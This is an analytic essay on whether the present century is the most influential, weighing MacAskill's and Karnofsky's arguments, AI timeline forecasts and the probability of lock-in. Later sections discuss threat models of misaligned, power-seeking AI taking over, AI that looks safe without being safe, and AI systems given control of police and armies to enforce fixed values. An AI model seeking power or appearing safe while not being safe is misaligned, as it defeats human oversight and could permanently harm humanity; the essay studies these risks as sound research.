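MacAskill's stronger option is to doubt c, mainly because later people will know more. He points out that well-educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that mice came into being in piles of straw, and that slavery was natural. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of a nuclear winter, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. People today still don't know how well civilization would recover from a catastrophe, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous good.

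He illustrates the value of waiting with an example. A unit of resources does one unit of good if its owner decides correctly and none otherwise. If you have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and some future person has an 80% chance, handing over the resources produces an expected gain of 0.2 units of good. On this view, even if AI transforms the world this century, someone in a later century could still do more good with the same money.

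This works only if AI leaves something for later centuries to decide, and it also depends on how quickly the extra knowledge comes. MacAskill includes AI among the tools that will make future people better informed, so much of the learning he expects may happen in the same century that AI arrives. That would make the present decade less influential than some later one without making the century less influential. Shlegeris holds roughly this view. He suspects that the year in which people build the first superintelligence will matter more than the present year, but he does not expect influence to keep rising for very long. If the risk of extinction rose along with influence, humanity would not have a long future.

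MacAskill also reasons in the other direction, from the low prior to a conclusion about AI. He attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that the development of superintelligence is the decisive moment for the rest of civilization, which would put c close to 1. He argues that anyone who finds the hinge claim too improbable must therefore reject this view. If the hinge claim has a probability of 0.1% and t is 50%, the view can have a probability of at most about 0.2%.

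The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a low posterior, which doesn't follow from a low prior alone. The chance that a random century is the one in which AI arrives is 1/N whether or not Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account is true. Finding yourself in that century therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and is no evidence against their account.

A commenter made a similar point with a story about a lottery. Alice is checking her ticket, and the first seven numbers all match when her phone dies. She wonders whether to give the $100 million to research on existential risk if she wins. The prior probability that a given person wins *and* that such a gift does a lot of good is minuscule, but that is because winning is so unlikely, and Alice has already matched most of the numbers. It would be strange for her to conclude from that prior that the gift would probably do little good.

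Lewis objected that people could have used MacAskill's reasoning to rule out nuclear winter before any scientist had studied it, because a serious risk of extinction from nuclear war would also make the present unusually influential. He thought something must be wrong if one could answer questions about climate models and AI engineering by estimating future population.

Another participant suspected a selection effect, since a far-reaching theory has many implications and a critic can pick whichever looks least probable. If a true theory has 50 unrelated implications, each with a 5% chance of looking absurd, the chance that at least one does is 92%. The participant didn't know how much weight to give this effect, and it better explains an implication with a prior of one in twenty than one with a prior of one in a million trillion. MacAskill's complaints that the arguments are informal and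 little examined are better grounds for doubting the account. They are reasons to choose a lower c, and they apply equally whether humanity lasts ten centuries or ten million.

### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Karnofsky made the main published argument from AI forecasts to something like the hinge claim in a series of blog posts in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In an interview about the series, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he summed it up in three claims. Humanity could eventually become a stable, digital civilization that spans the galaxy. This could take ten years instead of 100,000 if machines took over advancing science. Available forecasts suggest that AI able to do that may arrive this century. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".

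Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gave these probabilities:

- AI of roughly this kind arrives by 2036 with a probability of more than 10%, by 2060 with about 50%, and by 2100 with about two thirds.
- If it does, there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. Misaligned AI might take their place, or "digital people", meaning simulated people who can copy themselves and live at high speed.
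- If that happens too, there is at least a 50% chance that whoever or whatever is then in charge can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years.

Multiplying the figures for 2100 gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 33% for the first two steps and 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 17% for all three. Karnofsky puts the overall probability that the phrase is true, on at least one reading, at 15–30%. This is close to the two products, although his "at least" would suggest a slightly higher range.

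The two ends of the range belong to different claims, which Karnofsky explains on a companion page, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. This could be the most important century *for humanity*, because it is people's best chance to shape a large future in which humans are no longer in charge. He gives this at least an even chance if PASTA arrives this century. It could also be the most important century for *all intelligent life in the galaxy*, if whoever is in charge locks in values that then spread to other stars. He gives this at least 25%. In the formula, his t is two thirds and his c is a half or a quarter, so becoming certain that PASTA will arrive this century could multiply either result by at most 1.5.

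Only the claim about the galaxy comes close to the hinge claim. The claim about humanity allows that a later century may matter more to whatever replaces us, much as some century in the distant past may have been the most important one for chimpanzees. Neither claim is about how much good a unit of resources can do. If there is, say, a 50% chance that people alive now can affect the lock-in and no other century offers more influence, the 17% becomes about 8%.

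Karnofsky says he doesn't mean these numbers to be precise and chose the phrase "most important century" mostly as a wake-up call. He would still consider the series broadly right if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. In the interview he said much of the argument might hold even if there were only a 0.1% chance that this is the most important century. He wasn't sure of that, and Open Philanthropy was acting on the belief that the chance was much higher.

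A forum commenter thought that Karnofsky tended to conflate the arrival of transformative AI with the claim that this is the most important century. The commenter argued that even if AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one, more of that size could follow before civilization becomes stable. If there were ten equally important revolutions in ten different centuries, c would be only 10%. Another commenter replied that AI could speed up change so much that many of the later revolutions also happen this century, and saw no way to argue for a chance as low as 10%. Karnofsky gave a similar answer. So c depends partly on how quickly change follows the arrival of AI, and a fast transition supports Karnofsky's view.

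### How much evidence Karnofsky needs

Karnofsky takes the argument from low priors seriously and says it is close to what was once his own biggest hesitation. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

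He answers by asking when a galaxy-wide civilization might begin. He finds it reasonable to expect one within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that one begins within the next 100. Either assumption gives each century a probability of about 1 in 1,000. He says this is still about 100 times too low for his conclusion. That slightly understates how much evidence he needs, since the exact Bayes factor is 176 for reaching 15% and 428 for reaching 30%.

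He finds some of that evidence in the fast growth that MacAskill also cites. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. AI research is also very young. Davidson's method, which considers little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build human-level AI, gives a 20% chance of success by 2100. Going from 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds requires a Bayes factor of only 8. Combining Davidson's 20% with Karnofsky's values of c already gives 5% or 10%, without considering how AI systems work or how fast they are improving. In this argument, the value of c needs the most justification.

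Karnofsky also considers the objection that many people have believed their own cause to be hugely important, and most of them must have been wrong. He distrusts arguments this general because, he says, somebody presumably does live in the most important century, and reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it is dangerous. In a history of a million centuries, the rule "it is never now" would be right 999,999 times and wrong only when the most is at stake. That is a good reason to investigate the claim and to act on a modest probability, but it doesn't raise the probability that the claim is true.

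Karnofsky also cannot appeal to an expert consensus. In *AI Timelines*, he acknowledges that no field of experts studies these questions and that the people who discuss them form a small, homogeneous and insular group. Open Philanthropy produced many of the reports he relies on, though it paid outside experts to review most of them. He argues that waiting for a mature field to form could take too long, and that publicizing the claim is the best way to attract critics who might refute it. He says his confidence grew as he looked into the details. This is some evidence for the claim, but a critic like MacAskill would want to hear the same from people outside the group.

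### Counting years, people or inventions

In 2024 two bloggers argued over a simpler version of the prior. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer objected to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is about to transform humanity. DeBoer calculated that if our species lasts 300,000 years and Harari lives for 100, Harari's life covers ".33%" of human history. The correct figure is 0.033%, which strengthens his argument. He asked why anyone should expect such a small share of history to include its most important period, and said that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. He added that technological and economic growth slowed sharply from about 1970.

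Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticized, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right prior depends on the kind of event, an argument that loosely follows Ord. Asteroids strike at random times, so the chance that the largest strike in human history comes in a given 100-year lifetime is indeed about 0.03%. But if every person is equally likely to be the greatest playwright, the chance that the greatest playwright is alive now is about 7%, because about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Alexander thinks great inventions follow technological and economic progress.

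Alexander first measured that progress by the size of the world economy, which has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born. In absolute terms, that is two thirds of all growth. But doubling a small economy may matter as much as doubling a large one, so he preferred a logarithmic scale, on which he put the share at about 20%. He also tried total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, because people who say that progress has slowed usually cite it. That gave 15% on a logarithmic scale, which he took as his best guess for the chance that the greatest advance so far happened in deBoer's lifetime.

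Alexander then followed the economist Robin Hanson in defining a singularity as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled the 15% and got a prior of about 30% for another one within a lifetime. Strictly, 0.3 is the expected number of such changes in a lifetime, and if they occur at random, the chance of at least one is 26%.

The logarithmic share also depends on the starting point. A threefold rise is 20% of the total only if the economy has tripled five times in all, starting from about half a trillion dollars. A Stone Age economy was far smaller. If five million people each produced $1,000 a year, it totaled $5 billion and has since tripled about nine times. The share is then 11%, and doubling it gives 22%. These corrections are small compared with the gap between 30% and deBoer's 0.033%.

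However, deBoer and Alexander were estimating different things. DeBoer doubted that we live in the most important period of human history, whereas Alexander's 30% is a prior for an event of a certain size, which makes it a rough prior for t in the terms used above. Multiplying it by the illustrative c of 15% gives the hinge claim a probability of 4.5%. Alexander also put the chance of an apocalypse in one's lifetime at perhaps 7%, the share of all people born so far who are alive today. He admitted that this doesn't really answer the question, because the apocalypse might be millions of years away.

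Alexander thinks people should be quick to give up such priors. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should drop that number at once. Watching the progress of AI can likewise change t quickly, but it does much less to settle c, because no one can yet observe the centuries after AI arrives.

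## The probability of transformative AI by 2050

Forecasters seldom estimate the probability that transformative AI arrives this century, which is the input to the hinge calculation. They usually give the year they expect a milestone to be reached, sometimes assuming that it will be reached at all. These milestones range from automated programming to the automation of every job. Most forecasts therefore need some arithmetic before use here.

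### From a median year to a probability

The broadest recent forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year they expect this if it happens.

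AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median year of 2050. This is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050, and the institute's own heading leaves out the condition. But the median of 2050 covers only the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century:

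P(by 2050) = P(by 2100) × P(by 2050, if by 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

With a 90% chance of arrival this century, the same median would give 45% by 2050. The experts also gave a conditional 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60% if the chance of arrival this century is 80%. At that 80%, the unconditional chance reaches one half when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which linear interpolation between the published points puts around 2057.

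The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. This implies a 40% probability by 2047, and about 44% by 2050 if the superforecasters' probability rises as fast after the median as the experts' does.

Multiplying two medians is a shortcut that gives the median expert's exact probability if the experts who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, which is plausible but not certain. The experts also disagree a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's views are therefore probably more spread out than the range from 2039 to 2065 suggests.

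### Shorter timelines

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which has a question on when somebody will announce the first general AI system. In late October 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people had a median of November 2030, and its middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score well on tests of academic knowledge and programming.

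These dates give a 75% chance by October 2036 but no figure for 2050. To get one, suppose that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which is a common assumption for forecasts with a long tail. The median is 4.0 years away and the upper quartile 10.0 years, a ratio of 2.5. In a bell curve the upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so:

one standard deviation = ln(2.47) ÷ 0.674 = 1.34

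distance of 2050 from the median = ln(23.2 ÷ 4.04) ÷ 1.34 = 1.30 standard deviations

That corresponds to 90% by 2050, and the same curve gives 98% by 2100. The 2100 figure is probably a little high, because a February 2025 copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave 1.7% to dates after 2199, more than this kind of curve would give.

The median has also moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to April 2033 a year later, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and then back to 2030. Swings of this size matter a lot for five-year plans but have much less effect on the probability of transformative AI by 2050.

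Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

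The group's August forecast says more about 2050. In it Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers:

| | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 |

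The medians are barely two years apart, but the dates by which each forecaster would be 90% sure are 40 years apart. A forecaster's median is therefore a poor guide to their probability of transformative AI by 2050. That probability is over 90% for Kokotajlo, 90% for Halstead and about 83% for Lifland (using the same method as for Metaculus).

An automated coder is only a step towards transformative AI. A later milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", the group's term for AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by 2035 at 80%. He then gave equal probability to four options for the further wait, capping it at two, five or ten years or leaving it uncapped. The wait is therefore ten years or less in at least three quarters of cases, so the chance of top-expert-dominating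 AI by 2045 is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The figure implied by his forecast must be higher, because many of the uncapped waits will also be short.

All these forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the August ones assume progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The hinge calculation requires a probability that allows for a deliberate slowdown. For illustration, if there were a 10% chance that governments hold AI back until after 2050, a forecast of 90% would fall to 81%.

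Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But modest measures would hardly affect a forecast for 2050, and only a halt lasting decades would make much difference. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

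### What researchers said about tasks and jobs

Forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of milestone. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues took part in the largest survey of AI researchers. Some of them, chosen at random, estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The median was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey one year earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts. A different group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median was 2116.

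The review attributes the difference to deployment, since full automation of labour also requires companies to adopt the machines. But in both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do all tasks in 2047 and still need another 69 years to be capable of all jobs. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in wording. Perhaps respondents think of things computers already do when they read "every task", and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

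The question about tasks implies a probability of about 53% by 2050. For occupations, the researchers gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and the bell curve that matches both estimates gives about 20% by 2050 and 45% by 2100. Asking about occupations instead of tasks is enough to more than halve the probability for 2050.

### Which milestone is closest

Transformative AI, as defined earlier, changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. None of the timelines measures that directly. The table compares the milestones, with "about" marking figures from the fitted curves.

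| Forecast | Milestone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 | machines able to do every occupation | about 20% | about 45% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 40% | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | about 44% | 80% |
| Researchers, 2023 | machines able to do every task | about 53% | about 79% |
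| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | automated coder, if nobody slows progress | about 83% to over 90% | about 94% or more |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | general AI that passes a set of tests | about 90% | about 98% |

An automated coder or a machine that passes the Metaculus tests could exist for some time before daily life changed much, so forecasts of these milestones will tend to overstate the chance of transformative AI by a given date. Forecasts of when AI will automate every occupation will tend to understate that chance, because AI could transform the economy long before it can do every job.

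Of the definitions in the table, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI comes closest to transformative AI. It requires a system that can do all office work, is available to buy, and stays within a cost limit. It would be surprising if such a system had smaller effects than the steam engine. The match is imperfect because many employers would keep a human worker if the system cost five times as much, at least until the price fell, and because the panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

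In the same survey, the institute also asked about AI's effects, but only up to 2040. The question was where AI would then rank on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's measure of how important technologies are. Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If transformative AI means level 9 or above, the experts give it a 35% chance by 2040 and the superforecasters 31.5%.

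These figures are higher than one would expect, given that the experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at only about 22%. This may be partly because 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, whereas the AGI figures are medians. Some panelists may also think AI can matter as much as agriculture without meeting the strict definition of AGI. Either way, the answers about AI's effects suggest that a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2050 isn't too high and may be somewhat low.

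Metaculus forecasters expect AGI early, but their median forecast for world economic growth five years after it arrives is just 7.4% a year, about twice the present rate. Only 35 people answered that question, so the forecast is weak evidence. Growth of 7.4% would double the world economy in ten years, which is fast but not obviously a second industrial revolution. Taking the forecast seriously therefore means lowering the 90% before using it as a probability of transformative AI.

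### How recent forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared people's expectations of AI with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

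Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, although he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year earlier.

The forecasts were furthest off on new mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and by October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had done better, as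 Murphy and colleagues reported, but its median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

The panel may also expect AGI too late. If, for example, progress is 1.5 times as fast as the panel expects, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would bring as much progress as it expects in the 36 years to 2062. Its conditional probability for 2062 is about 70%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% instead of 40%.

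That is a sizeable correction, but one reason to be careful with it is that the misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend in AI progress since 2024 would last, and many forecasts assumed that it would partly fade. It lasted, so those forecasts were wrong for the same reason, which makes their misses closer to one mistake than to a dozen.

Most of the misses also concern test scores and revenue, whereas transformative AI is about effects on the world. Forecasters have done better at predicting those effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. A system can go from failing a mathematics test to nearly perfect marks in a year and a half without changing the work done in many offices.

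Eighteen months is also a short period, and forecasts made decades ahead have also been too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The record since 2025 is a good reason to move forecasts for the next few years forward. It is a weaker reason to change a forecast for 2050, and very little evidence about whether AI will arrive between 2050 and 2100 if it hasn't come by 2050.

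The panel changed its views only slightly in response to events. Among members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They gave their second answers in spring 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics.

During the main debate about the hinge claim, from 2019 to 2022, some forecasters' probabilities of transformative AI by 2050 were lower than they are now, and others' were much the same. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which compared the computing power needed for AI with that of the human brain, had a median date of 2050. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the probability of AGI at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Superforecasters' figure for 2050 has since roughly doubled, while their figure for 2100 has risen by only five points.

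### Three values, and why the whole century counts

A low estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 20%, from the 2023 survey's question about occupations. It suits someone who wouldn't call AI transformative until it could do practically all work, or who distrusts forecasts of anything sooner. It is hard to defend as a best guess, because respondents to the same survey gave 53% when the question was worded differently, and the pace of AI progress has since surprised most researchers.

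The middle value is 40%, from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel is broad, and the milestone its experts forecast is the closest match to transformative AI. Given the forecasting record and the panel's answers about AI's effects, 40% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The high value is 90%, which is Halstead's August figure for an automated coder and roughly what the Metaculus forecast implies for general AI. Using it for transformative AI assumes that large effects follow within a couple of decades at most and that nobody halts progress for long.

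The hinge claim, however, compares centuries. If AI arrives in 2080 and fixes the course of the future, this century is as decisive as it would be if AI had arrived in 2030. The number to put into the calculation is therefore the probability by 2100, which is about 45% in the low case, 80% in the middle one and 98% in the high one. (Someone who means the next hundred years, and not the calendar century, can add the years to 2126. That raises the low figure to about 53%.)

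The estimates also differ less over the longer period. The high value is four and a half times the low one for 2050, but only about twice the low one for 2100. In the middle case, half of the probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls after 2050, so mistakenly using the 2050 figure of 40% would halve AI's contribution to the hinge claim. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of about two thirds by 2100 lies between the low and middle cases.

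## The probability that AI brings lock-in, and that people now can affect it

Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, another century could still be the most influential. That depends on c, the chance that the century in which AI arrives is also the one that ranks first. It helps to split c in two:

c ≈ lock-in probability × influence probability

The lock-in probability is the chance of lock-in this century, given that transformative AI arrives this century. The influence probability is the chance that this century is the most influential, given that both happen. Their product is slightly lower than c, because this century might be the most influential even if lock-in came later, for instance if people now shaped the values of those who bring it about. If lock-in this century had a 30% chance, and this century had a 5% chance of being the most influential without it,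 the product would be 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5 percentage points lower than c.

### How AI could make values last

One objection to the idea that AI could bring lock-in is that nobody has yet managed to fix the course of the future, although many rulers have tried. MacAskill, who now works at the AI strategy group Forethought, replies in its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves wildly and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all three limits.

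MacAskill takes the main mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world, and its leaders want to keep a constitution in force forever. They train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and give that AI control of the police and the army. They store copies of the AI in many places, so no single accident can destroy them all. As the AI systems that enforce the rules learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

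Lock-in is possible without a single world power. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build their military AIs to obey it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Lock-in is also possible without constant repression, because rulers who can design their citizens' preferences can create a population that supports them.

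Lasting control could also grow out of a brief hold on power, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the danger of losing power falls. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of losing power is 10% in the first decade and halves each time the period doubles. The chance of keeping power forever is then:

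0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … = 81%

But if the government's chance of falling stays at 10% for each period, it has only a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods, which is about ten million years. To stay in power that long, rulers need their yearly risk of losing power to fall faster than their planning periods lengthen.

These mechanisms may make lock-in possible, but that doesn't mean anyone will carry it out. MacAskill argues that somebody probably will try, because people in power have so often tried to entrench their beliefs. In the 13th century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Such cases are good evidence that people want to entrench their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they will succeed, since the Church later failed to prevent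 the Reformation. The argument therefore depends mainly on what technology will make possible, for which there is no track record.

Karnofsky relies on lock-in for his claim that this is the most important century for the whole galaxy. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough".

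### What the published estimates cover

The probability of lock-in depends on how much of the future must be settled for it to count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature of the world locked in once people's uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen significantly. MacAskill prefers this definition to others but notes that it has no sharp boundary. Whether the United States or China dominates after superintelligence arrives could count as locked in, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition. The hinge calculation requires a stronger form of lock-in, after which hardly anyone can change the broad course of the future.

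MacAskill's essay gives no probability that AI brings a lock-in people now can affect. He calls it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have lasting effects. His only relevant number is for the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread), which he expects to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

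The simplest way to turn this into a lock-in probability is to suppose that the century settles either everything or nothing. If the chance that it settles everything is L, the variance that remains is on average 1 − L of what it was, so L is one third. MacAskill cites a 90% forecast that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100. If all of the lock-in comes through AI, the lock-in probability is then:

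(1/3) ÷ 0.9 = 37%

However, the variance could fall by the same amount without complete lock-in. For example, this century might be certain to settle which country dominates, and that might account for a third of the variance, with the rest left to later generations. The 37% is therefore a rough reading of MacAskill's view, not his own estimate.

Karnofsky's estimate is closer to the probability needed for the calculation. He thinks that if AI that automates science arrives this century, there is at least a 25% chance that whoever is then in charge will lock in values that spread to other stars.

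Most other published numbers concern catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6 and attributed almost two thirds of it to misaligned AI, as MacAskill reports. That makes the risk from AI roughly 10%. This is the probability that AI arrives *and* causes a catastrophe, whereas the lock-in probability assumes that AI arrives. To convert one to the other, we divide by the chance that AI arrives, which at 80% gives about 13%.

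Other estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In an endnote to his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the chance that misaligned AI takes over this century at around 3%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, then raised this to more than 10% by May 2022. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. They put the chance of transformative AI by then at 81%, which implies about a 31% chance of takeover if it does arrive.

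One critic of MacAskill's book used Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps. In the critic's version, the steps are that people can build AI capable of seeking power, that they have strong incentives to do so, that making it safe is much harder than making it look safe, that some systems then cause enormous damage, that humanity permanently loses control, and that this ruins the future:

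0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 35%

Without the first step, the arrival of such AI, the estimate is 44%. People who had thought hard about the question gave estimates from 3% to 35%, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

All the catastrophe figures are too low as estimates of lock-in in one respect, because a future can become fixed without being ruined. MacAskill and his co-author Assadi give an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered pathogens, and governments can prevent this by forming a strong world government. That lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but makes the future permanently 5% worse. If a future without either problem is worth 1, the expected values are:

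without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Forming the government is the worse choice here. It makes a form of lock-in certain but removes the risk of extinction, so a forecaster who tracked only existential risk would record an improvement.

A commenter on the argument suggested that most possible lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, the catastrophe figures miss less than the example suggests, though they still omit every lock-in that turns out well.

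The figures are also too high in some respects. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 includes risks from pandemics and other sources unrelated to AI. An AI takeover might not cause lock-in either, since the AI systems might keep changing or competing with one another. The table shows the main errors.

| Estimate | Event | Main errors as an estimate of lock-in, given AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: about 17% | existential catastrophe this century, from any cause | omits lock-ins that aren't catastrophes; includes other causes |
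| Ord, 2020: roughly 10% | existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century | too low: omits other lock-ins and allows for AI not arriving |
| MacAskill, 2022: around 3% | takeover by misaligned AI this century | too low, for the same reasons |
| Samotsvety, 2022: 25% | takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | probably too low, unless many takeovers leave the future open |
| Karnofsky, 2021: at least 25% | lock-in of values that spread to other stars, given AI | a lower limit; omits extinction and lock-ins confined to Earth |

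### Why another century might still rank first

MacAskill's main positive reason for expecting later people to have more influence is that influence has grown along with knowledge, and knowledge will probably keep growing. He calls this the inductive argument. He adds that better education, nutrition and computers may also help make future people much more intelligent.

If lock-in happens this century, however, later people will have little left to decide, whatever they know. C. S. Lewis wrote in *The Abolition of Man* that if one age gains the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases, those who come after "are weaker, not stronger", even if it leaves them wonderful machines. So the inductive argument is mainly a reason to doubt that lock-in will come this century, and it has much less force once we assume that it will.

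MacAskill acknowledges that the argument has limits even without lock-in. Learning will slow down eventually, and every generation that waits has less of the future left to improve. The case for moral progress also depends on whether there are moral facts to discover. If there are none, the Victorians, who would have disliked many of our values, had good reason to spend their money on their own aims instead of leaving it to us.

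Past centuries are more serious candidates for the most influential, because lock-in in our time does not reduce what people could have done earlier. Shulman thinks it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than today for one more altruist to work directly on reducing long-run risks. Almost nobody was working on them then, and he argues that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does far more good per person than enlarging it by 1% later. He says this holds even without hindsight about which dangers would turn out to be real.

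MacAskill had claimed that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risk from AI. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other computing pioneers had discussed it, and MacAskill conceded that his claim was at least too strong. But he still didn't know how likely he would have been to choose AI in the 1950s. As a warning, he mentioned the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists who concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s.

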